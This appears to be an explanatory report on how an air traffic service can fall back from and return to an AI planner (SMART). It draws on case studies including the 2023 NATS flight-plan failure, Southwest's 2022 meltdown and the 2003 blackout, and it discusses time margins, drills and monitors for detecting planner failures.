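At 3:54 p.m. the FAA stopped adding aircraft to the system, but controllers still had to use unreliable equipment to handle the flights already in the air. The number of those flights falls only as they land, and a flight that has just left New York for Los Angeles can be hours from landing.

Some of those flights also needed more attention than usual. At least 827 had diverted by 7:05 p.m., according to Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*. Of these, 670 returned to their departure airports and 157 landed elsewhere. Each one needed a new route and room at an airport while departing aircraft still occupied the gates.

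When radar is unreliable, FAA rules have controllers assign aircraft different altitudes, or space them by time, distance and pilots' position reports. Officials have not said which of these methods controllers used on November 13.

When an AI planner stops, the flights it has already rerouted are still in the air. The operation therefore has to choose a fallback state in which its staff can handle both the work in progress and any new work they allow.

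### Backups that fail with the main system

In Bedford's account, the flood traveled along a backup line that the FAA had to keep the site connected if the main one failed. But a connected backup can also carry a fault into the rest of the network. Such a fault is harder to prepare for than a line that goes dead, because the backup has to cope with equipment that is sending too much.

The FAA's backups had failed in simpler ways before. In spring 2025, controllers guiding flights into Newark lost their main line, and an FAA official told Congress that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", according to CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus*. The agency decided to add a third line. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled both the main and secondary data paths for Dallas, and the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

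A similar failure hit the Northeast on September 21, 2026. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) says one severed cable in New Jersey took out both the main and backup circuits. Hindustan Times reports that both links failed and that a construction crew had cut the backup. If one cable carried both circuits, the FAA had no independent backup. Otherwise, it lost two separate paths on the same day.

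Identical copies have a related weakness. ERAM has two identical channels, so one can take over if the other breaks. But if the network sends inconsistent radar data to both, the second channel will show the same errors as the first. A planner and a fallback can likewise fail together if they share a data feed, login system or data center.

To test how independent a backup is, staff can first trace both paths from the original data to the manager's screen and mark every cable, supplier, power source and piece of software that the paths share. They can then disconnect the main path during a quiet period and run on the backup for several hours at normal load. They should also make the main path misbehave in a test network by flooding it with messages or sending it old data, because disconnecting a line would not have revealed the fault of November 13.

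They have to repeat these tests after every significant change. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, a senator asked Duffy why L3Harris was working at El Dorado on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy explained that the FAA's department had treated El Dorado as a remote site whose failure could do little harm.

### Rules for ships, reactors and power grids

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term "fallback state" in its code for autonomous ships. Under its timetable, the IMO was to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and bring a binding one into force in January 2032. In the drafts, designers work out a fallback state in advance for when a ship can no longer stay within the conditions in which it can operate safely. A ship needs more than one, because dropping anchor may be safe in a quiet bay but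 dangerous in a busy channel. Similarly, an air traffic service might keep its last plan on a clear morning but go straight to pre-agreed rates in a storm.

Many nuclear control rooms now display operating procedures on a computer, which could fail in the middle of a task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms therefore call for paper copies, which should match the screen in content and layout. The crew also needs a way to find out which procedures were open and which steps they had finished, so they can continue from the right place on paper.

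Traffic managers would have the same difficulty if SMART stopped with 40 recommendations at different stages. They could guard against this by printing a list every 15 minutes, or saving one on a separate computer. The list would show which flights each recommendation affects, who has accepted it, and which aircraft have left.

The strictest of these rules apply to the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard EOP-008 requires grid operators to have a plan for losing their main control center. The plan must name who decides to switch to the backup and whom the operator will notify. The backup must be fully working within two hours. Neither center may depend on the other for the functions the standard requires. Each year the operator must time the switch and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

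The FAA has some similar rules for the loss of a facility's own services. Each air traffic facility must have a contingency plan and run at least one exercise a year, and plans for en route centers must include contingency routes. An air traffic service that uses a planner could adopt the grid's requirements for independence and a timed test, but two hours may be too long, because managers who lose SMART at 3 p.m. need a working fallback well before the six flights reach the split at 4:15.

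### Switching to the fallback

One named person on each shift should have the authority to declare the fallback. At the FAA, that would naturally be the manager on duty at the Command Center. Staff in Washington or at any facility can ask the manager to declare it, but the manager shouldn't need the vendor's agreement or a consensus among the airlines. The Command Center normally consults facilities and airlines before a ground stop, but that may be impossible when communications are failing.

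The manager then announces which fallback state applies, when it starts and when the next review is. The manager should also say whether the planner has stopped or has become untrustworthy, because that determines what people may do with its earlier advice. The table illustrates what each desk might hear in the Reagan National storm example, and is not an FAA procedure.

| Desk | What the duty manager tells it | What it does with existing plans |
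|---|---|---|
| SMART specialists in Washington | Stop forwarding recommendations | Save the last output and the data behind it for investigators |
| Command Center planners | Use the pre-agreed routes and rates for storms | Withdraw every recommendation that no facility has accepted |
| Managers at en route centers | The new hourly limits, and which reroutes still stand | Recheck accepted reroutes for flights that haven't left |
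| Supervisors | Expect more traffic than the planner forecast, and keep spare controllers | Cancel staffing changes that relied on the forecast |
| Airlines | Which flights keep their routes and which need new ones | File new plans, and load fuel for the new route |
| Controllers | What traffic to expect, and who will assist them | Handle the aircraft already in the sector as usual |

Flights fall into three groups when the planner fails. If nobody has accepted a recommendation, canceling it is simple. If a facility has accepted it but the aircraft is still at the gate, a manager should check by hand whether the new route fits the fallback rates. Aircraft already flying should normally keep their routes, since turning them around creates work and burns fuel. But if the planner has been giving bad advice, managers need to look at the airborne flights first, because those flights have the least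 time left to correct a mistake.

### Returning to the planner

The FAA reopened the airspace on November 13 without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. L3Harris had isolated the two suspect sites, and technicians turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. Duffy put the number at 69, which matches the 68 earlier installations plus El Dorado. FOX 4's *FAA ground stop* reports that the suspect routers then went to L3Harris's headquarters in Florida for testing. The agency also paused further installations until it knew the cause, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

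With thousands of aircraft stuck on the ground, it was reasonable to remove the suspect equipment and restart before anyone had a full explanation. A service that has lost only its planner can wait for better evidence before trusting the planner again, because its flights are still moving, though they may be late.

Service can also come back too early. After the Dallas failure, crews worked overnight but only partly repaired the system, and the FAA stopped traffic again the next morning for up to 30 minutes, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. A planner that returns and fails again could do more harm than one that stays off, because managers would have to change systems twice during a busy day.

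Before a manager lets the planner's advice back into the operation, the staff should check that:

- engineers have found the cause, or have removed the part they suspect and tested the planner without it;
- the weather, traffic and staffing data are current, and match at least one source that the planner doesn't use;
- the planner knows what people did in its absence, including new routes, lower rates and canceled flights;
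- nobody can accept a recommendation left over from before the failure;
- the planner has done well in *shadow mode*, running on live data without affecting the operation, in conditions like those in which it failed.

The last check may take days. If SMART gave bad advice in a thunderstorm, a week of clear skies won't show that engineers have fixed the problem.

The return can be gradual. As the 2025 shutdown ended, the FAA first lowered the required cut in flights from 6 percent to 3 percent and only later canceled the order. Managers could bring SMART back the same way. They might begin with its suggested order of arrivals, which is easy to reverse, and wait longer before accepting a reroute or sending spare controllers home. Until then, they should keep to the rates they used during the fallback so they have room for the traffic if SMART fails again.

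## Working out how much people can handle without the planner

Falling back to agreed routes and rates is safe only if the staff can keep up with the traffic those rates allow. An operation's *fallback capacity* is the amount of work per hour that people can handle safely without the planner. If the operation has expanded while relying on its software, this may be a small fraction of the normal rate.

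Staff don't usually have to rely on that capacity alone as soon as the planner fails. A planner that fails at noon has already produced plans for the next few hours, and people can use those while they begin working by hand. The *time margin* is the time from the planner's failure until its absence first affects tactical control. It can be much shorter than the period the stored plans cover, as a 2023 failure in the UK showed.

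### The UK flight-plan failure of August 28, 2023

NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, uses a system called FPRSA-R to process flight plans. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, sends NATS the plan for each flight. FPRSA-R works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace, and another system passes this to the controllers who will handle the aircraft. Controllers depend on work FPRSA-R has done hours earlier, as they would with an AI planner, although FPRSA-R isn't an AI system and doesn't make recommendations.

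At 8:32 a.m. on a public holiday, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software identified where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

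FPRSA-R shut down to avoid sending controllers corrupt data. Its backup had a separate power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this happening. The review panel reported in a July 2024 addendum that the 2018 version of the software had a check that would have passed the plan to a person and let the software carry on with the others. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known the check existed.

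With both copies down, staff had to enter plans by hand. FPRSA-R typically processed 800 plans an hour at busy times, and staff could enter about 60. The control center at Swanwick had seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The center at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter full plans.

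The system that supplies controllers with flight data still held plans for the next four hours, but the repair took almost six. Each time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, it received the same faulty plan from the front of a message queue and shut down again. The engineers thought they had stopped all messages from reaching it, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complex fault, according to the company's own investigation (NATS). An engineer with more detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive.

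NATS didn't contact Frequentis Comsoft until 12:39 p.m. The supplier estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

The failure caused no reported safety incidents, and about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated. But it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights airlines canceled. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Its 34 recommendations include better contingency arrangements and reviews of how NATS tests software and which systems need a backup with different software. The panel also thought FPRSA-R should have been able to set a faulty plan aside and continue.

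### How long the stored work lasts

Suppose a system has prepared work for the next H hours when it fails. The operation normally uses L plans per hour, so the store contains H × L plans. People add M plans per hour by hand while the operation keeps using L, so the store shrinks by L − M each hour. If M is less than L, the time until the store runs out is:

H × L / (L − M) = H / (1 − M/L) hours

With four hours of stored work and people working at 15 percent of the normal rate, this gives 4 / 0.85, or about 4.7 hours. At 50 percent it gives eight hours. People therefore have to handle a large share of the normal load before they gain much time.

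Staffing for that large share can be expensive. NATS calculated that reaching 80 percent of the automated rate would take about 200 extra staff around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. The formula gives 20 hours at that rate, more than three times as long as the repair took. The 2023 failure cost enough to pay for those staff for seven to nine years. But they would have protected NATS against only one kind of failure, and the company expected that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified.

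For the actual failure, M was 60 and L was about 800. People could therefore work at 7.5 percent of the normal rate, and the formula gives 4 hours 19 minutes, which would have taken NATS to 12:51 p.m. The exact value of L makes little difference. NATS expected roughly 480 flights an hour that day, judging by the limits it set, and using that number instead adds only 15 minutes.

The stored data ran out at 12:32 p.m., exactly four hours after the failure. NATS had begun limiting flights at 11 a.m., less than two and a half hours in.

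### Why the UK margin was shorter

Stored plans become less accurate as flights change speed, altitude, route or departure time. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating the plans of aircraft already in the air. This kept controllers' information accurate but left little time to enter new plans. M in the formula should include only the new plans people can add after making these corrections.

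Corrections can pile up quickly. As a rough example, four hours of data at 800 plans an hour is 3,200 plans. If one in 20 of them changed each hour, staff would have up to 160 changes to enter in the first hour, more than twice what they could manage if each change took as long as a new plan.

For this reason, NATS told the panel that it would have to limit flights after about two hours, however many hours of data it stored. A larger store would only contain more outdated plans. The same is true of a planner that makes recommendations six hours ahead but depends on a storm forecast that is reliable for two.

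NATS also had to act early because it couldn't hold flights that had already left. Suppose a typical flight takes two hours to reach UK airspace. To reduce traffic by 12:51 p.m., NATS would have had to start holding departures by 10:51 a.m., which is close to when it did. The limits didn't apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighboring regions.

The disruption itself creates work, so L can rise just as M falls. Airlines look for other routes and departure times, and the people at the terminals must also enter each change.

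Demand also varies during the day, so an hour-by-hour calculation may show plans running out sooner than one that assumes a constant rate. Imagine an air traffic service that uses 40 plans an hour, has four hours of them in store and can produce 20 an hour by hand. The formula gives eight hours, so after a failure at noon the plans should last until 8 p.m. But suppose storms double the need to 80 an hour from 4 p.m. At that point 80 plans remain, and the staff use 60 more each hour than they produce, so they run out at 5:20 p.m.

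Some NATS staff expected traffic limits only near the end of the four hours, while those managing the traffic planned to impose them sooner. A written time margin would have given the engineers and the operations room the same deadline.

### Cutting demand before the store is empty

If the repair takes longer than the stored plans last, people will have to produce every plan the operation uses. The operation must then cut demand to M, because the shortage would otherwise grow every hour. The previous section describes ways to do this.

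NATS cut traffic in steps, starting at 11 a.m. with a limit of 360 flights an hour, about 75 percent of what it expected. At 12:30 p.m., two minutes before the stored data ran out, it lowered the limit to 60, the number of plans that people could enter by hand in an hour. At 1 p.m. it lowered the limit to 30, as warnings from neighboring countries about approaching aircraft added to the manual work. Staff exempted 365 flights while UK-wide limits were in force, so actual traffic stayed above the published numbers.

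An operation can make a smaller cut earlier. The table shows the choice for an imaginary service that uses 50 plans an hour, has a four-hour supply in store and can produce 10 an hour by hand. With the plans made by hand, the store would last five hours at the normal rate. The service wants to keep flights moving for 10 hours in case the repair is slow.

| When the cut starts | Stored plans left | Flights per hour it can then allow until hour 10 |
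|---|---|---|
| At once | 200 | 30 |
| After 2 hours | 120 | 25 |
| After 3 hours | 80 | 21 |
| After 4 hours | 40 | 16 |
| After 5 hours | 0 | 10 |

Apart from rounding, every row allows the same total of 300 flights over the 10 hours, 200 from stored plans and 100 from plans that people make. An early cut spreads those flights out, so airlines and airports don't face a sudden drop from 50 an hour to 10, but it wastes capacity if engineers fix the fault in two hours. Waiting is a worse option than it looks in the table, because stored plans get worse with age and each hour of waiting puts more aircraft in the air.

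The service also needs to tell airlines how long the cut is likely to last, or at least when it will make its next decision. NATS first spoke to most of them at 11:47 a.m., more than three hours after the failure, and several small airports and airlines learned of it from the news. Without a repair time, airlines canceled flights well into the evening. At 8:30 p.m., after NATS had lifted every limit, Gatwick was expecting four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20.

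The airlines told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that they would have liked a warning even if the fault had turned out to be minor. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. The panel sided mostly with the airlines and recommended earlier notice with frequent updates. A warning that does not commit anyone to canceling flights would meet part of NATS's objection.

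Engineers can also use the time margin to decide when to ask for help. By 10:12 a.m., the NATS engineers had run out of ways to fix the system remotely. NATS contacted its supplier at 12:39 p.m. and had the system working 1 hour 48 minutes later. If the engineers had called the supplier at 10:12 and the work had taken just as long, the system would have returned at noon, before the limit fell to 60 flights an hour.

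The work might have taken longer without the engineers' earlier efforts, which the supplier said helped it rule out several causes. Even so, NATS found that its procedures for escalating an incident contained few time limits. An operation could require its engineers to call the supplier once a quarter of the margin has passed, even if they think they are close to an answer.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

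NATS could at least reduce its workload by letting in fewer flights. Southwest Airlines had a harder problem just before Christmas 2022, when a winter storm hit the United States and left the airline's crews and aircraft scattered across 50 airports. The disruption overwhelmed its outdated crew-scheduling system, according to Air Freight News.

Chief Operating Officer Andrew Watterson later told a Senate committee that Southwest did not have enough de-icing equipment. He said the crew-scheduling software then couldn't keep up with the delays and cancellations (The Spokesman-Review, *'We messed up' in holiday travel meltdown*, 2023). Weather alone doesn't explain the collapse, because other airlines recovered quickly from the same storm (FlightGlobal).

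To put a crew on a flight, a scheduler has to know where the pilots and cabin crew are, how many hours they can still legally work, and whether they can reach the aircraft. If another flight is canceled while the scheduler is working this out, the crew assignment may already be wrong. People doing this by hand would be slower than the software Watterson blamed, and would fall behind sooner.

Suppose schedulers can rebuild 60 crew assignments an hour while new cancellations break 40. If half of the rebuilt assignments fail before the crew can fly, only 30 an hour are useful, and the backlog grows by 10 an hour instead of shrinking by 20. Working faster may not help if the schedulers are using old information. In the time-margin formula, M should count only plans that are still correct when someone uses them.

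A small cut in flights may not be enough, because each cancellation can leave a crew and an aircraft in the wrong city, which creates more work for the schedulers. Southwest eventually canceled most of its flights to reset the network. With that many flights canceled, crews and aircraft move around less, so staff have time to find out where everyone is before they build a new schedule.

Southwest canceled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Air Freight News puts the cancellations at more than 16,700 over 10 days. That was nearly half of the airline's schedule in that period (Muntean and Isidore, *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022*, 2023).

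The department found that Southwest had broken consumer protection law in three ways. Its call center gave passengers busy signals and hours-long waits, the airline failed to tell many of them promptly that their flights had changed, and it paid thousands of refunds late. The $140 million penalty was 30 times larger than any the department had previously imposed for consumer violations.

None of these findings concerns crew scheduling. The department also investigated whether Southwest had published an unrealistic schedule, but closed the investigation without reaching a conclusion. The evidence about scheduling therefore comes mainly from the airline and its pilots' union. The union said it had warned for years about outdated technology and crew-scheduling processes, according to Fortune's *Warnings were ignored, poor performance was condoned* (2023). A union has its own reasons to criticize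 management, but Watterson's admission supports its complaint about the software.

In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation waived $11 million of the penalty that Southwest was due to pay the following month. According to the department's *Southwest Airlines* (2025), it did so because the airline had invested $112.4 million in its network operations control, which the department credited with improving punctuality and reducing cancellations.

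The call center failed for a similar reason to the scheduling system, since more people needed help than it could serve. An air traffic service that loses its planner should expect the same overload, as airlines and facilities call to ask which routes still apply. If the managers who plan by hand also answer those calls, fallback capacity will be lower than it looks on paper.

### Setting the numbers before a failure

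An operation should use a drill to measure how fast its staff can plan without the planner, because their own guesses are a poor basis for a safety limit. Staff turn the planner off in a simulation of a busy day and work for several hours, since a rate they can sustain for 20 minutes may be too fast for an afternoon. The simulation should include late changes, wrong information and telephone calls. Observers count only the plans that are correct and arrive in time. The operation should base its limit on the slowest hour, and repeat the drill often enough to notice if staff are losing speed through lack of practice.

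The drill should involve other organizations too. The UK panel recommended that the whole aviation sector regularly rehearse major incidents. NATS had relied on telephone conferences to update airlines and airports, but they couldn't handle the number of people who needed them. The panel thought a realistic test would have exposed this problem beforehand.

The operation then compares the manual rate with its busiest day. For SMART, this might be a Friday in summer with storms on several major routes. An average day would overstate the margin, because planners matter most when many flights need new routes at once. Staff should work through the day hour by hour to find the worst time for a failure, which may be a few hours before the peak.

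The calculation also has to use the number of people actually on shift. Suppose eight managers at the service in the table produced 20 plans an hour in a drill, which gives a margin of 6 hours 40 minutes. On a holiday the service might have only five managers, one of whom answers the telephones. The other four produce 10 plans an hour, and the margin shrinks to five hours. Extra people help only if they have the training and a terminal to work at, as the example of the staff at Prestwick shows.

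The same goes for the people who will repair the system. NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance, so fewer specialists were on site on a public holiday with heavy traffic but no maintenance. Keeping a specialist on site at all times would have required 102 more engineers and cost at least £11.5 million a year. The panel suggested the cheaper option of bringing specialists in for the summer and other busy periods.

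With these numbers, the operation can decide when the demand cut will begin and how deep it will be. To set the latest start, it subtracts the time flights spend in the air and the notice airlines need from the calculated margin. If the margin is five hours, flights take up to two hours and airlines need 30 minutes, the duty manager must announce the cut within 2 hours 30 minutes of the failure. The operation should then subtract more time because stored plans go out of date. NATS got about two usable hours from four hours of data. Half of the stored time is a sensible starting estimate until an operation has results from its own drills, although it is based on only one failure.

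The deadline can move earlier if someone else has to commit sooner. Suppose SMART fails at noon on the day of the Reagan National storms, and the calculated deadline for managers to announce a cut is 2:30 p.m. The spare controllers in that example go home at 2 p.m., so the supervisor needs to hear before then that more traffic may come, even if managers haven't yet decided how many flights to hold.

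The duty manager should have these times on a single page, worked out for each shift. For a failure at noon, the manager might have to warn supervisors and airlines by 12:15, call the supplier by 1 p.m. and announce the cut by 1:30 unless the planner is working again by then. The page should also list the new hourly limit, which must fall to the manual rate by the time the stored plans run out. The manager can act sooner if plans are going out of date quickly, but shouldn't postpone the cut just because engineers expect to fix the planner soon.

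Regulators can ask to see these calculations before they approve a system. The UK regulator had chosen not to audit changes to FPRSA-R, partly because it considered a failure unlikely to endanger aircraft. The 2023 failure didn't endanger aircraft, but the regulator hadn't looked at how few flights the fallback could support. The panel recommended that the regulator give more weight to that number when deciding which systems to audit.

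## Noticing that the plan has failed

The deadlines on the duty manager's page count from the moment the planner fails. If SMART goes wrong at noon and nobody notices until 2 p.m., the manager has already missed the 1:30 deadline for announcing a cut. How soon people notice depends largely on how the planner has failed.

### Three kinds of failure

A failure is easiest to notice when the planner stops running. When the NATS flight-plan software shut down in 2023, engineers took hours to find the cause, but it was obvious that the system had failed.

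A planner can also keep running on bad or old data. If the staffing feed froze at 6 a.m., SMART could keep recommending routes all day through sectors whose controllers had since called in sick, while its screens looked normal.

A plan can be poor even when the data are current and the software runs as designed. The planner might underestimate how quickly a line of storms will grow, or send flights to a sector that is below its stated capacity but has a difficult mix of traffic.

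In their October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress asked how SMART performs "under severe weather, degraded data, or system outage conditions". An operation needs evidence about all three, because good results in one would reveal little about performance in the others.

Bad data and poor plans may not become apparent until the planned hour arrives, and by then managers have changed the outcome by acting on the plan.

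Suppose SMART forecasts that 17 aircraft will be in a sector at five o'clock, when the sector can handle 15. Managers hold several flights, and at five o'clock there are 12. The plan may have prevented an overload, or only 14 aircraft might have come without it, in which case the managers delayed flights unnecessarily. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the managers hadn't held the flights.

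The planner's work is easier to check if it records two forecasts, one of the traffic if nobody acts and one of the traffic if managers accept the plan. Managers who accept the plan can then compare the second forecast with the actual traffic. If SMART predicted 11 aircraft in the sector under the accepted plan and 14 arrive, something went wrong, even if the controller could handle all 14.

### Automation surprise

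Much of the research on automation surprise comes from airline cockpits, a setting that *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) made familiar to other fields. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. It explains that a surprise begins when the automation is doing something different from what the crew thinks it is doing. A pilot may have entered the wrong setting, or the system may have changed modes by itself.

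Crews usually noticed the difference when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or climbed through the altitude where it should have leveled off, which could leave too little time to recover. They seldom discovered it from their displays.

Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

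SMART can't change a flight's route by itself, so a traffic manager using it is safer than a pilot in one respect. But a planner can still revise its advice without being asked. One complaint that Woods and Sarter collected from pilots, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in," would apply equally to a planner.

For example, SMART might recommend the western path at 10 a.m., an eastern one at 10:15 and the western one again at 10:30. If the two paths are almost equally good, a tiny change in the storm forecast can reverse their ranking. The manager sees the advice keep changing but can't tell whether the weather is uncertain or the software has a fault.

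The manager may also be surprised when a recommendation serves a goal she doesn't know about. Suppose SMART recommends sending six flights west, partly to avoid a storm and partly to free space for flights to New York. When the storm clears, she expects the recommendation to disappear, but it stays. She may wrongly conclude that SMART has old weather data or has found a danger she can't see.

A planner can reduce these surprises by showing what changed since the last update and what each recommendation is meant to achieve. It can also keep its earlier advice until a new route would save a set amount of delay, such as five minutes per flight. That amount has to be small enough that the planner still responds promptly when a storm changes course.

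*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019), published more than two decades after the cockpit studies, still describes such surprises as a significant safety concern. Dekker describes a divide between researchers who attribute them to an individual's thinking and those who look at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. For a planner, the first view would be a reason to train the manager more, and the second would be a reason to work more on what SMART displays and how the Command Center and local facilities share it.

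### Experienced controllers with a faulty aid

Experience doesn't guarantee that people will notice when software misses something. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers with a decision aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. They simulated a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take the main responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart. Controllers would manage the flow and step in only if two aircraft came too close.

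In one experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the other experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better when they worked by hand.

The same tool therefore caused both the benefit and the harm, depending on whether it was right. The evidence of harm is narrow, though, because it concerns only one conflict. In their pooled analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues gave this study a 0 for performance after a breakdown, perhaps because they compared degrees of automation and not the faulty aid with manual work.

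Metzger and Parasuraman also tested people watching for conflicts between aircraft already in flight. A traffic manager has more time to check a reroute, but at 10 a.m. the display shows no converging aircraft that would reveal a mistake in it.

### The North American blackout of August 14, 2003

In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, according to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* cites some estimates that put the cost at $6 billion or more. The blackout began when trees touched high-voltage lines in Ohio, which is not unusual in summer. It spread partly because two organizations that should have seen the problem were relying on software that had failed. The software wasn't AI, but an AI planner could fail in the same ways.

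FirstEnergy, the utility that owned the lines, had a control system that sounded an alarm when equipment changed state. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and the operators took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, which they could have read screen by screen if they had known they needed to. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) found that the utility had nothing to warn operators that the alarm program had failed.

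At 2:41 p.m. the server running the alarm program failed. The program moved to the backup server while still stalled, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. Several charts in the control room kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last valid reading, according to the NERC analysis in EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

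The servers paged the computer support staff, who finished restarting them at 3:08 p.m. The staff saw every expected program running and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They hadn't told the operators about the failure and didn't ask them whether the alarms now worked.

MISO, which oversaw grid reliability across much of the Midwest, had separate trouble with its state estimator, a program that calculates the grid's condition from measurements. At about 12:15 p.m., the program couldn't produce a good answer because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and corrected the status, but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch.

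His colleagues discovered this at about 2:40 p.m. By then a tree had knocked out another line, and the program failed again because its model still showed that line as working. When an engineer suggested this explanation, a MISO operator mistakenly told him that the line was in service. The program didn't return to full automatic operation until 4:04 p.m.

MISO also had a tool for watching critical lines, but it took outage data from a database that utilities had up to 24 hours to update. When FirstEnergy lost its first major line at 3:05 p.m., the tool's calculations still included the line as available. With current data, the tool would have shown by 3:10 that losing one more line would cause an overload, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. That line failed at 3:32.

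People outside FirstEnergy noticed the trouble first. A neighboring utility called at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly tripped, and others called later. The operators compared these reports with their own outdated information and discounted the calls. At 3:41 the control room lights flickered as a third major line failed. A minute later, 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped working, an operator concluded that the alarm system had malfunctioned, according to Electric Energy Online.

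At 4:06 p.m. another line failed and started a cascade that operators could hardly have stopped. NERC considered the missing alarms a necessary cause, along with the untrimmed trees and several others, so working alarms might have been enough to prevent the blackout. But it would still have been hard for the operators to decide, within half an hour, to cut off many customers around Cleveland while the lights were on.

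### The storm that caused 19 diversions

The 19 Reagan National diversions are a more recent example of changing conditions making a plan obsolete. According to MeriTalk, Bedford cited them in support of SMART because he believes its weather data could have helped planners route flights around the fast-moving storm.

He may be right, but SMART could also fail in the way the example describes. A route planned to avoid a forecast storm can still run into it if the storm arrives an hour early.

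The FAA could test Bedford's claim by giving SMART only the data available at each point that day, then checking when it would first have recommended a different route. The agency should run the same test on days when a storm slowed down or missed the airport. Software that predicts an early storm every time would have prevented those 19 diversions, but it would also delay many flights unnecessarily.

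### Monitors for the planner

*Automation* (1997), a National Academies review of air traffic control technology, said that automation was far from able to detect its own failures. An operation can partly solve this problem by monitoring the planner with separate programs, each of which detects some failures and misses others.

A monitor can check whether the planner is working at all by sending it a test case every few minutes. The case might be an imaginary sector with 20 aircraft and room for 15, which the planner should report as overloaded. This is better than checking whether the program is running, because FirstEnergy's support staff did that and still missed the frozen alarms. If the planner fails the test, the monitor should warn the duty manager as well as the engineers.

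*Age of data.* The monitor compares the age of each measurement with a limit for that kind of data. A radar image might expire after 10 minutes and a staffing roster after a few hours. The monitor has to count age from the time of measurement, since an old file can arrive in a new message. This check would have raised doubts about MISO's database, but it can't detect recent data that are wrong.

*Forecast error.* Managers can start testing a 10 a.m. forecast for 5 p.m. at 11 a.m., because the planner has also predicted where the storm will be at 11 and at noon. If the storm is 30 miles ahead of its predicted position at noon, the forecast for 5 p.m. is probably wrong as well. The monitor should save every forecast before the planner updates it, so that a later version doesn't hide the error.

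Actual traffic is a less reliable test because controllers may correct a bad plan without reporting it. Woods and Sarter found that pilots' skill usually makes up for clumsy automation, which is why poor design causes so few accidents. An air traffic service could look for the same effect by counting how often controllers put flights into unplanned holds or supervisors split a sector at short notice after accepting a recommendation.

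A manager can check the planner against a simpler model, which might assume that each storm will keep its present speed and direction, and add up the flights that airlines have filed. Where the two disagree, the manager can examine the planner's recommendations first. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, because the simpler one will often be less accurate. While the FAA still has TFMS, its older planning system, it could use TFMS traffic forecasts for this comparison. If both models use the same faulty data feed, they will agree on a wrong answer.

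A monitor can detect instability between updates by counting how often the planner reverses its advice, and flag any flight whose recommended route changes more than twice in an hour. It should also flag advice that never changes, because a planner with a frozen weather feed can look steady, as the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts did.

*Conditions outside the tested range.* The operation keeps a list of the weather, traffic and staffing conditions in which it has tested the planner, and warns managers when the day's conditions fall outside that list. The first 50 days of SMART's operational use ran from September 21 to November 10, so they included no midsummer thunderstorms or January snow. Tests on past data can fill some of these gaps, but combinations of conditions are harder to cover. For example, the FAA might have tested a storm and a staff shortage separately but never together.

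People will notice some failures that no monitor detects, but this helps only if managers listen to them. In a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell described a complaint from a whistleblower at the facility that guides aircraft into Washington's airports. The whistleblower said that FAA leaders had told controllers to always use an older tool for spacing arrivals, even when the controllers judged it unsafe. The claim is unproven and concerns a different system, but such an order would discourage controllers from reporting the failures that managers need to know about.

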